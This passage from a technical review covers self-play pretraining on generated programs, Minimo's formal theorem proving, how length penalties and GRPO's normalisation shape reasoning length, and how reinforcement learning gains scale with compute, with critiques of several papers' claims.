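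The researchers also tested *in-context learning*, which means working out a task from examples in the input without further training. In one task, each example contained two numbers and their sum, such as 5, 9, 14, and the learner had to complete the next example. At first it guessed common bytes, then it began copying earlier ones. It added the lower half of each number's binary digits correctly after about four examples and the upper half after about eight. It reached almost 100% on reversing strings, looking up pairs from a list, and tracking a stack of items. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability, and those trained on grammars were good only at looking up pairs.

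### What people still chose

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters and could read at most 4,096 bytes at a time. The method may not work as well at larger sizes, and Cowsik and colleagues expect that scaling it up may require a more expressive programming language.

They also chose settings such as the learning rate by picking those that gave the lowest average loss on web text and DNA. This can't have taught the learner much about either, since choosing among five values for each of four settings, for instance, conveys less than 10 bits. But it may have made the scaling curves look smoother or steeper than they would have if no natural data had been used for tuning. The gains on images and music are cleaner evidence because tuning didn't use those data.

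The researchers chose the reward by searching through several candidates at small scale. If they judged the candidates by loss on natural data, as in the comparison above, natural data influenced the reward too.

They also added ten shortcut instructions for operations that human programmers often use. One multiplies a cell's value by three and adds the result to the next cell, which makes the sequence 1, 3, 9, 27 easy to write. The random-program baseline had the same shortcuts, so they can't explain why self-play did better. But the shortcuts did give the generator some help from human programming experience at the start.

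### Universal structure and contingent facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain their results by dividing what a model learns into two parts. *Universal structure* is the patterns that many different processes share, such as copying, recursion and nesting. *Contingent information* is facts about one world or dataset, such as the spelling of English words or the capital of France. Bloem gives an example of the difference. In most data, a character that is common at the start of a string will probably be common at the end, but which character is common depends on the string.

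They extend a standard formula for the loss of a language model with $N$ parameters:

$$L = L_0 + a\,N^{-p} + b\,D_c^{-q} + c\,D_u^{-s}$$

Here $D_c$ is the amount of contingent information the model has, $D_u$ is the amount of universal structure, $L_0$ is the lowest possible loss, and the remaining letters are positive constants. Computation can increase $D_u$, but $D_c$ has to come from the world. Self-play therefore shrinks only the last term and leaves the third as a permanent addition to the loss. The formula can't hold literally when $D_c = 0$, because the third term would be infinite.

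The experiment gives good evidence that universal structure exists and that computation can produce some of it, because nothing else could have improved predictions of melodies by a model that had only seen the output of small programs. It gives much weaker evidence about how much of ordinary pretraining consists of learning such structure. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that learning this structure may be an important part of pretraining, because self-play's exponents are similar to those for natural data. But they didn't measure $D_c$ or $D_u$ separately, and they had to assume that self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate. The published exponents for natural data also come from other models, trained in other ways.

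A more direct test was to continue training on natural data. A 24.4-million-parameter model that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio to converge, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. On images, it needed 421 million instead of 588 million. But the gap in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training, which suggests that the randomly initialized model had learned most of the same patterns from the natural data. The self-play runs were also allowed up to 34 billion tokens, so a run that used them all would have to give about 200 later models a head start before it saved any tokens overall.

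A "universal" predictor can still be unreliable on some kinds of data. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a predictor can be almost ideal on average and still do very badly on a kind of data that is rare in its training. If its average loss exceeds the ideal by $\eta$ and the rare kind makes up a share $w$ of the training distribution, the extra error on that kind, summed over the whole sequence, can be of order $\eta/w$. For a gap of 0.01 bits and a share of one in a million, $\eta/w$ is 10,000. The theorem is a reason to give more weight to the kinds of data that matter. Cowsik and colleagues' generator shifts weight towards data the learner can make progress on, which may not resemble English or music.

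### Mathematics from axioms alone

A similar test is possible in mathematics, where a verifier can check proofs exactly. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave a small, randomly initialised transformer only the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. Their system, Minimo, uses one network both to write conjectures and to guide a Monte Carlo tree search for proofs.

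An untrained network would almost never write a meaningful statement, so at every step Minimo blocks any symbol that couldn't lead to a well-formed one. After "2 + 1 =", for example, it allows a number but not another equals sign. The untrained prover proves only about 10% to 20% of the early conjectures, because the rest are false or too hard for it.

Minimo also learns from failed searches. While trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it may derive 2 + 1 = 3. It then treats the search as a successful proof of that statement, a technique called *hindsight relabelling*. A single search can yield hundreds of new true statements this way. The network trains on these proofs and learns which statements were hard for it to prove, so that it can aim for hard but provable conjectures in the next round. Without relabelling, it increasingly produced trivial conjectures, often 0 = 0 with unnecessary assumptions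 attached.

Minimo trained for only five rounds of 200 conjectures. In group theory, the average proof of a generated conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Minimo also got better at proving 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches formal proof, although it hadn't trained on any of these. In arithmetic, only the final version could prove from the axioms that $(n+1)+m = (n+m)+1$, which takes induction.

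These are elementary results, and Poesia and colleagues identify a reason why more rounds might not lead to deeper ones. Minimo can't save a theorem and use it in later proofs, so every proof starts from the axioms and can become exponentially longer than it needs to be. The network mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer. The hardest one in group theory was that if $e=(g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$, where $e$ is the identity element, which leaves any element it multiplies unchanged. The proof takes nine steps, but the conjecture reduces to the identity equalling itself. As with the "or" clauses in SGS, measured difficulty rose without the mathematics becoming more interesting.

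## Length incentives and length penalties in reasoning training

The answers of reasoning models often get longer during training, as Minimo's conjectures do. Some of the extra text improves accuracy, and some appears only because the update rule favours it. A length penalty can remove both kinds.

### Why answers grow

A reward based only on correctness is the same for a correct answer of 100 tokens as for one of 10,000. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time when it answers directly and 50% of the time when it also checks its work. Checked answers then score higher on average, so training makes checking more common and the average answer gets longer. Many researchers took the increasing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers as a sign of better reasoning.

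Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned this reading in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave R1-Zero's base model 500 MATH problems and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reconsidered its work more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did.

Much of a long answer may also contribute little. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li et al., 2026) split models' reasoning into pieces and measured how much each piece raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Only 4% of the pieces had a gain above 0.5, and such pieces were rarer in longer answers. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey, reports that very long reasoning doesn't consistently improve results and that the best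 length varies by task.

### How GRPO favours long wrong answers

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The policy gradient for answer $o_i$, with advantage $A_i$, should therefore add up the contributions of all its tokens. GRPO averages them instead, dividing by the number of tokens $|o_i|$. Leaving out the clip, the two updates are

$$\text{policy gradient: } A_i \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}), \qquad \text{GRPO: } \frac{A_i}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})$$

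Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. Each token gets −0.002 in a 500-token answer but only −0.0002 in a 5,000-token answer, so the update discourages the long answer a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones. The net effect depends on how many answers are wrong and how long the correct ones are.

The bias can even reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a problem, and each answer's score changes in proportion to $p_i(a_i - \bar a)$, as in the entropy example. Here $a_i$ is the answer's advantage, either unchanged or divided by its length in thousands of tokens, and $\bar a$ is the average of $a_i$.

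| Answer | Probability | Tokens | Change in score, no division | Change in score, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 5,000 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Wrong, short | 45% | 500 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Wrong, long | 45% | 5,000 | −0.15 | +0.09 |

Both wrong answers become less likely without the division. With it, the update takes so much probability from the short wrong answer that the long wrong answer gains about as much as the correct one.

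Liu, Chen and colleagues correct this in Dr. GRPO by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum answer length, so that every token counts equally. They compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With both methods, answers grew while the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward levelled off. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was similar. Some of the growth was therefore useful, and some was a side effect of the formula. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the length term, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation.

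The problem is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, and all five divided the loss by answer length, although the published PPO formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

DAPO identifies the same weakness from its effects. Very long answers full of gibberish and repetition went unpenalized, and both length and entropy rose in an unhealthy way. DAPO's fix divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. This raised the AIME 2024 score by only one point, from 41 to 42, but the paper reports that it made training more stable.

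### What a longer answer is worth

Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways. Using 8,000 tokens it succeeds 60% of the time, and using 1,000 tokens it succeeds 50% of the time. With no penalty, the long approach earns more. If every answer pays a charge of $\lambda$ per thousand tokens, the expected rewards are

$$\text{long: } 0.6 - 8\lambda, \qquad \text{short: } 0.5 - \lambda$$

The two rewards are equal when $7\lambda = 0.1$, or $\lambda \approx 0.014$. Above that, the short approach has the higher reward, so training favors saving 7,000 tokens over 10 points of accuracy.

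If only correct answers pay the charge, the expected rewards become $0.6(1-8\lambda)$ and $0.5(1-\lambda)$, which are equal at $\lambda \approx 0.023$. The long approach survives a higher charge because it pays only when it succeeds. The difference is much larger on problems the model rarely solves:

| Success with 8,000 tokens | Success with 1,000 tokens | Threshold, all answers charged | Threshold, correct answers charged |
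|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.036 | 0.106 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.003 | 0.087 |

In the bottom row, long reasoning triples the success rate, but a penalty of 0.005 on every answer is enough to make its expected reward lower than a short answer's. The model would then stop using the approach most likely to produce its first successes. If the same penalty applied only to correct answers, long reasoning would still be well ahead. In the top row, the extra tokens don't improve the success rate, so any penalty makes the short answer the better choice.

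### The main penalties

*Truncation* is the simplest penalty. An answer that passes a limit $L$ earns nothing, and otherwise the usual reward applies:

$$R = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } \ell \le L \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > L \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ is the answer's length in tokens. Every training run has some limit, so nearly every run includes this penalty, even if the developers don't think of it as one.

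A cut-off answer may have been going well, so scoring it as a failure adds noise. When the DAPO team left truncated answers out of the update altogether, the AIME 2024 score rose from 30 to 36. They later added a *soft overlong penalty*, which grows gradually before the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - \ell}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < \ell \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \ell > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

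The length penalty discourages excessively long answers without affecting those of ordinary length. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5, while one of 10,000 loses nothing. Adding the penalty raised the score from 38 to 41.

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI released in January 2025, compares answers to the same question with each other. If the shortest has $\ell_{\min}$ tokens and the longest $\ell_{\max}$, answer $i$ gets

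$$u_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives $u_i$ on top of its ordinary reward. A wrong answer receives $\min(0, u_i)$, so it gets no bonus for being short but is still penalized for being long. If the answers to a question are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens long, their $u_i$ values are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. The scale adjusts to each question, so a hard question that needs long answers isn't automatically penalized more. Moonshot trained without the penalty at first because the penalty could slow early learning.

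L1, which Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in 2025, lets the user request a length. The prompt asks for $n$ tokens of thinking, and the exact version of the reward is

$$R = c - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

With $\alpha = 0.0003$, a correct answer that uses 2,000 tokens when 1,000 were requested earns 0.7. A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested length $n$ as an upper limit. A correct answer of length $\ell$ earns $\alpha(n-\ell) + 0.5$, clipped to between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns 0.

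Other methods charge only correct answers. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, use a *powered* penalty, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

$$R = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\ell^{\gamma}}$$

With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, cutting a correct answer from 900 tokens to 400 raises its reward from 1.13 to 1.20, while cutting one from 10,000 to 8,100 raises it by only 0.004. The incentive to shorten is strongest for answers that are already short, which usually belong to easy questions. A correct answer always earns at least 1 more than a wrong one.

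### DLER and the cost of poor optimisation

Earlier attempts at truncation had usually reduced accuracy. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that the optimisation caused this drop. They used a 4,000-token limit to train 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and identified three problems.

Truncation makes rewards noisier, which makes GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation less reliable. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch raised accuracy by about 3 points at a similar response length. The clip was also blocking updates to rare but useful words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the clip's upper limit allowed these updates and prevented entropy collapse. At the start of training, all 16 attempts received no reward on nearly half the problems, mostly because the answers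 were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of problems. DAPO's dynamic sampling removed both kinds of problem.

With all three fixes, the 7-billion-parameter model's average answer length fell 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and the smaller model's fell 77%, from 10,499 to 2,466. Accuracy rose on all five test sets for both models, including from 29.8% to 34.4% on AIME 2024 for the smaller model.

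Liu, Dong and colleagues then tried more elaborate penalties, including L1-Max, with the same optimisation. Each traded length against accuracy differently, and none produced responses that were both shorter and more accurate than the others. This is good evidence that optimisation had caused much of the earlier loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that a 4,000-token limit has no effect on accuracy, because the starting models had learned by imitation and reinforcement learning could improve them even if the limit reduced the gain. The right comparison would be with the same training without the limit.

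The stepwise experiment by Li and colleagues includes something close to that comparison. In their method, an answer pays for length only if it is correct and longer than the median correct answer in its group. If the median is $L_{\text{target}}$, the total charge is

$$P = \frac{\ell - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}$$

and piece $k$ of the reasoning pays a share proportional to $e^{-g_k/\tau}$, where $g_k$ is its gain in the log-probability of the correct answer and $\tau$ is a constant. An answer of 3,000 tokens with a target of 2,000 pays 0.5. If it had just two pieces, with gains of 0 and 1, and $\tau$ were 1, the useless piece would pay 0.37 and the useful one 0.13. Each piece also earns a reward for its own gain.

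| Version (1.5-billion-parameter model, five tests) | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Rewards for useful pieces, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Penalty spread evenly over pieces | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Penalty aimed at the least useful pieces | 53.4% | 3,486 |
| One length penalty on the whole answer, no rewards for pieces | 48.6% | 4,251 |

Most of the accuracy gain came without any length penalty. Targeting the least useful pieces, rather than spreading the penalty evenly, saved another quarter of the tokens but didn't improve accuracy.

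Answers also became 41% shorter with no explicit length penalty, whereas base models' answers usually get longer during training. One likely reason is that these distilled models began with very long answers, and training truncated any that exceeded 12,000 tokens.

### When the penalty takes over

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied runs that shrank answers until the model could no longer reason. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, with a reward that, apart from a bonus for correct formatting, was

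$$R = c + 0.3\,c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

The middle term pays extra for short correct answers. The last term applies to wrong answers and disappears when $\beta = 0$.

| Run | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| $\beta = 0$, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| $\beta = 0$, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
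| $\beta = 0.01$ | 65.8% | 901 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 61.8% | 991 |
| $\beta = 0.10$ | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of wrong answers leads to collapse, and that penalising only correct answers is necessary for stability but not sufficient. They attribute the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and the division rescales those differences to unit standard deviation however small the penalty weight $\beta$ is. In a group of 16, no standardised value can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, so their claim that the advantage can grow without limit as the lengths converge can't be right for the formula as written.

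A larger problem is that the paper's theory assumes longer wrong answers lose more reward, but in the formula above they lose less. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a limit of 8,192 tokens, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 8,000 loses 0.002. As printed, the last term should make wrong answers longer. GRPO-LEAD, another method in the comparison, gives every wrong answer a flat −1, so length affects the reward only for correct answers, and it also collapsed, to 55.8%.

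The collapsed runs also share a fixed bonus for shorter correct answers. Suppose all 16 answers to an easy question are correct, half with 400 tokens and half with 410. The bonus differs by less than 0.0004, but dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of +1 and −1, as large a gap as between right and wrong answers when half the group is correct. Ling and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried GRPO. Answers shrank very quickly, and the model optimized length at the expense of accuracy. They switched to RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

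This explanation fits more of the runs, but five runs on one small model are too few to establish the cause. Even the "stable" run with $\beta = 0$ did badly on harder tests, with its OlympiadBench score falling from 55.3% to 33.2%.

Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, adjusts the bonus during training. It measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers and cuts the bonus by 5% whenever accuracy drops by more than 2 points. After 1,200 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 was 88.4% and answers were 62% shorter. Accuracy on OlympiadBench stayed at 55.3%. However, ACOER's bonus started at 0.02, one-fifteenth of the fixed bonus, and nobody tested a fixed bonus of that size.

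### Whether penalties limit what a model can learn

A length penalty could do lasting harm if it removed long reasoning before the model had learned to use it. One precaution is to raise the token limit in stages. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2025 that started from the same distilled model as DLER, trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then 16,000, then 24,000. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. Short answers reduced the compute needed in the early stages, and the higher limits later let the model reason at greater length on harder problems. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the staging, since the model also trained for longer at each stage.

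ThinkPrune tightens the length limit over time instead. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it cut the responses of a model of the same kind from 9,775 tokens to 5,250 and left average accuracy at 47.7%. Accuracy rose on OlympiadBench but fell by 2 to 3 points on both AIME tests.

Answer length can change in stages even when the length limit is fixed. With DLER's full recipe, answers first shrank quickly and then grew again towards the 4,000-token limit, because dynamic sampling let in problems that needed longer reasoning as the model improved. Without dynamic sampling, easy problems dominated the updates and answers stayed at about 2,000 tokens.

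The AIME 2024 results of several methods give a rough idea of the effect on hard problems. The methods all started from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, but each team measured that model's score separately.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLER | 55.4% | 55.6% | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| DLER, then a 2,000-token limit on easier problems | 55.4% | 53.9% | 13,241 | 2,878 |
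| Stepwise penalty | 52.3% | 56.5% | 10,579 | 5,744 |
| L1-Max | 52.3% | 44.5% | 10,579 | 4,139 |
| Powered penalty, $\alpha = 4$ | 54.7% | 55.7% | 12,816 | 9,056 |
| Powered penalty, $\alpha = 10$ | 54.7% | 42.3% | 12,816 | 7,242 |

Models can evidently drop much of their reasoning without losing accuracy on hard problems. But too strong a length penalty hurts accuracy, even if it applies only to correct answers. Training on easy problems alone may add to the risk. Ling and colleagues trained only on GSM8K, a set of school-level questions. With $\alpha = 4$, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on GSM8K fell from 1,629 tokens to 218, and its answers on AIME also became shorter.

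Accuracy can also fall on particular benchmarks or difficulty levels when the average looks safe. ACOER slightly improved accuracy on the middle levels of MATH-500 but lowered it on the hardest level from 78.4% to 74.6%, a difference of five problems. DLER lowered the AIME 2024 accuracy of a stronger model, Nemotron-8B, from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this drop to the quality of the public training data. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes to the original model, scaled down by 30%. The resulting answers were still 46% shorter than the original model's.

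Average accuracy can also hide a change in coverage. With a cut-off of 4,000 or 5,000 tokens per answer, DLER's models beat the originals at every number of attempts up to 128, which is unsurprising because many of the originals' answers don't fit within the cut-off. With a 32,000-token cut-off, the original 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@k of 83.3% on AIME 2024 with 16 attempts per problem, while DLER's version needed 256 attempts to match it.

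Liu, Dong and colleagues present this as a gain, because the 256 short answers took 85 seconds in parallel and the 16 long ones took 221. But the short answers used more computation in total. At the average lengths in the table above, they come to about 830,000 tokens, compared with about 210,000 for the long ones. The smaller model reached 80% with 128 attempts instead of 64, but used less than half as many tokens in total.

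DLER therefore seems to have reduced coverage per attempt, as other kinds of RLVR often do. The test has only 30 problems, so one or two hard ones could account for the whole gap. Without a run that used the same training but no length limit, we also can't tell whether the limit or the reinforcement learning caused the gap.

### Whether shorter reasoning still gives the grounds

The reward in these experiments depends on the final answer and the length, so the model gets no direct reward for keeping the steps a reader would need to check the result. Some shortened answers still include them. In one example from Ling and colleagues, about how much more money two friends must raise, the original model worked through the problem twice in 265 tokens. The trained model used 54 tokens and still wrote out both calculations, $83 + 91 = 174$ and $200 - 174 = 26$.

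After training, answers to easy questions often had no separate thinking section. The section appeared in 26 of 1,319 answers on GSM8K, 162 of 500 on MATH500 and all 30 on AIME 2024. An answer without a thinking section can still include reasoning, as the example does, so these counts don't measure how many answers no longer included it.

DLER shortened answers mostly by reducing the number of steps, and each step stayed nearly as long as before. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 461 steps to 118. Correct answers fell from 245 steps to 108 and wrong ones from 736 to 131, so much of what disappeared was unsuccessful searching. Words that signal a change of approach, such as "wait" and "however", appeared about a quarter as often, so a reader sees fewer of the alternatives the model considered.

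The stepwise penalty is heaviest on steps that confirm a result the model is already sure of, because they add nothing to the probability of the correct answer. Such checks may still give a reader good reason to believe the solution.

Lee and colleagues warn that short answers can hide brittle reasoning, but their experiments, like the others here, measured accuracy and length. Existing tests could examine the reasoning itself. Zhu and Li describe Think-Bench, a set of 1,375 problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with each solution's essential steps marked. Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, so it could show whether the steps left after shortening are sound. Neither test would establish that the model relied on the steps it wrote.

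## How gains change as training compute grows

Most of the experiments on curricula, self-play and length penalties compared methods at a single training budget. A method can perform best at that budget but stop improving soon afterwards. Researchers plot performance against training compute to find out how long improvement lasts.

### Why accuracy has to flatten

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an accuracy curve must flatten even if the learner keeps getting better. Suppose a player starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 500 Elo points with every tenfold increase in compute. Its win rate goes from 50% to 95%, then to 99.7% and 99.98%. Each increase in win rate is smaller than the last, even though the rating rises by the same amount each time.

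A curve is evidence against open-ended improvement if it levels off well below the maximum and stays there when the developers enlarge the model or supply new problems. A rating that keeps rising over many tenfold increases in compute would be evidence for it, as would a learner that masters one test and then makes progress on a much harder one.

### The S-shaped fit

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring such curves. They trained language models on about 53,000 mathematics problems, kept back 1,000 for testing, and fitted the formula that Bailey and colleagues later used for SGS:

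$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

As before, $R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the halfway point and $B$ the steepness, but $R_C$ is now the average success rate and $C$ is in GPU-hours. With $B = 1.92$, the model has made 21% of its total gain by half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 79% by twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% by ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

The win rate in the Elo example follows this formula exactly, with $R_0 = 0$, $A = 1$ and $B = 500/400 = 1.25$. An accuracy curve can therefore be S-shaped even if ability grows forever. A ceiling below 1 is more worrying, because some attempts would still fail however long training continued.

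Khatri and colleagues combined the best techniques they found into a recipe called ScaleRL. Its fitted values depended on the setup:

| Setup | Ceiling $A$ | Steepness $B$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
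| Larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Three repeats of the standard run suggest an error margin of about 0.02 for the ceiling. Longer answers and larger batches slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling, so the worse settings would have looked better in a short experiment.

Numerical precision made an even bigger difference. The program that writes answers and the program that updates the model round numbers slightly differently, so they compute different probabilities for the same token. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding therefore caused much of the plateau at 0.52, which could easily have been mistaken for the limit of what reinforcement learning could teach this model.

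Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised the ceiling in these early tests. Khatri and colleagues say that length penalties, advantage normalisation and the curriculum mainly affect speed. Their results are less clear for the curriculum, because the fitted ceiling rose too when they permanently dropped problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

Each of the next runs used 16,000 GPU-hours and reversed one choice in the finished recipe. The performance ceilings all stayed within the error margin, even without the precision fix or CISPO, and the runs differed mostly in speed. So whether a technique raises the ceiling can depend on what else is in the recipe.

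### How far the largest run supports extrapolation

For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The results closely followed the forecast. A forecast for Scout, based on 16,000 GPU-hours, also remained accurate up to 45,000. This is good evidence that the early part of a stable run can predict the results of a run two or three times as long.

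The test is weaker evidence for the ceiling itself. According to the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The forecast rise between those points was at most 0.03, so a curve that kept rising slowly, with no ceiling, could have passed the test almost as well.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, and 0.74 when the fit began at 5,000. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, which is a good reason to prefer it. But that formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so even a correct ceiling wouldn't apply to a learner that keeps receiving new problems.

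*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base once on mathematics and once on mathematics with some programming. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the S-shaped curve predicted. The paper also proves that, under simplifying assumptions, both formulas approximate the same learning process over a short range. A good fit to either one therefore doesn't establish what happens at much higher compute.

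### Board games

Board games allow a cleaner test because a rating can keep rising until play is perfect. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. The existing program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

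Once play began to improve, the best rating for a given amount of compute rose by about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, until it reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. Each network levelled off, but the best rating kept rising because larger networks overtook smaller ones. A plateau in one training run can thus reflect the size of the network, even when the method could still produce much stronger play.

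Each one-step increase in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold. The 9 × 9 board took just under 3 hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued, a 13 × 13 board would take about 300 days and a 19 × 19 board nearly 100,000 years. Nobody has tested the trend that far, but it illustrates how improvement can last a very long time even in a game with a limit on how well it can be played. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

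Self-play in Hex also kept supplying well-matched opponents and new positions, whereas Khatri and colleagues' models went through the same problems again and again.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one *bit* of information per attempt, the amount in a fair coin toss. It provides less when the result is easy to predict. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

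$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit, if answers have 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 880,000 |

Pretraining gets information from every token. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight, that token provides 3 bits. At that rate, a 10,000-token text provides 30,000 bits, while the reward for an answer of the same length provides at most one bit. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

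Some bits of information are more useful than others. Many of the bits in pretraining concern names, spelling and other details that don't help with reasoning. Choosing the best of 1,024 methods that a model already uses takes only 10 bits. Reinforcement learning may therefore be efficient for making existing abilities reliable, but not for teaching many new facts.

### Ord's estimate of the cost

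*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, both published by OpenAI. In one, 100 times as much *inference* compute, which the model uses while answering, raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that slower rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute. In a later chart for o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold, which fits this estimate.

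Ord also estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used to come from about 100 times as much pretraining. He equates this with 1,000 times as much inference, citing Jones and the research organisation Epoch AI, and therefore with a million times as much reinforcement learning. The inference figure is uncertain. In Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search during play, so 100 times as much would replace about 225 times. With that figure, Ord's method gives about 50,000 instead of a million.

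Early increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to the total because they started from a tiny share. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that level in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase, and concluded that this kind of training was "nearing its effective limit".

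### Replies to the argument

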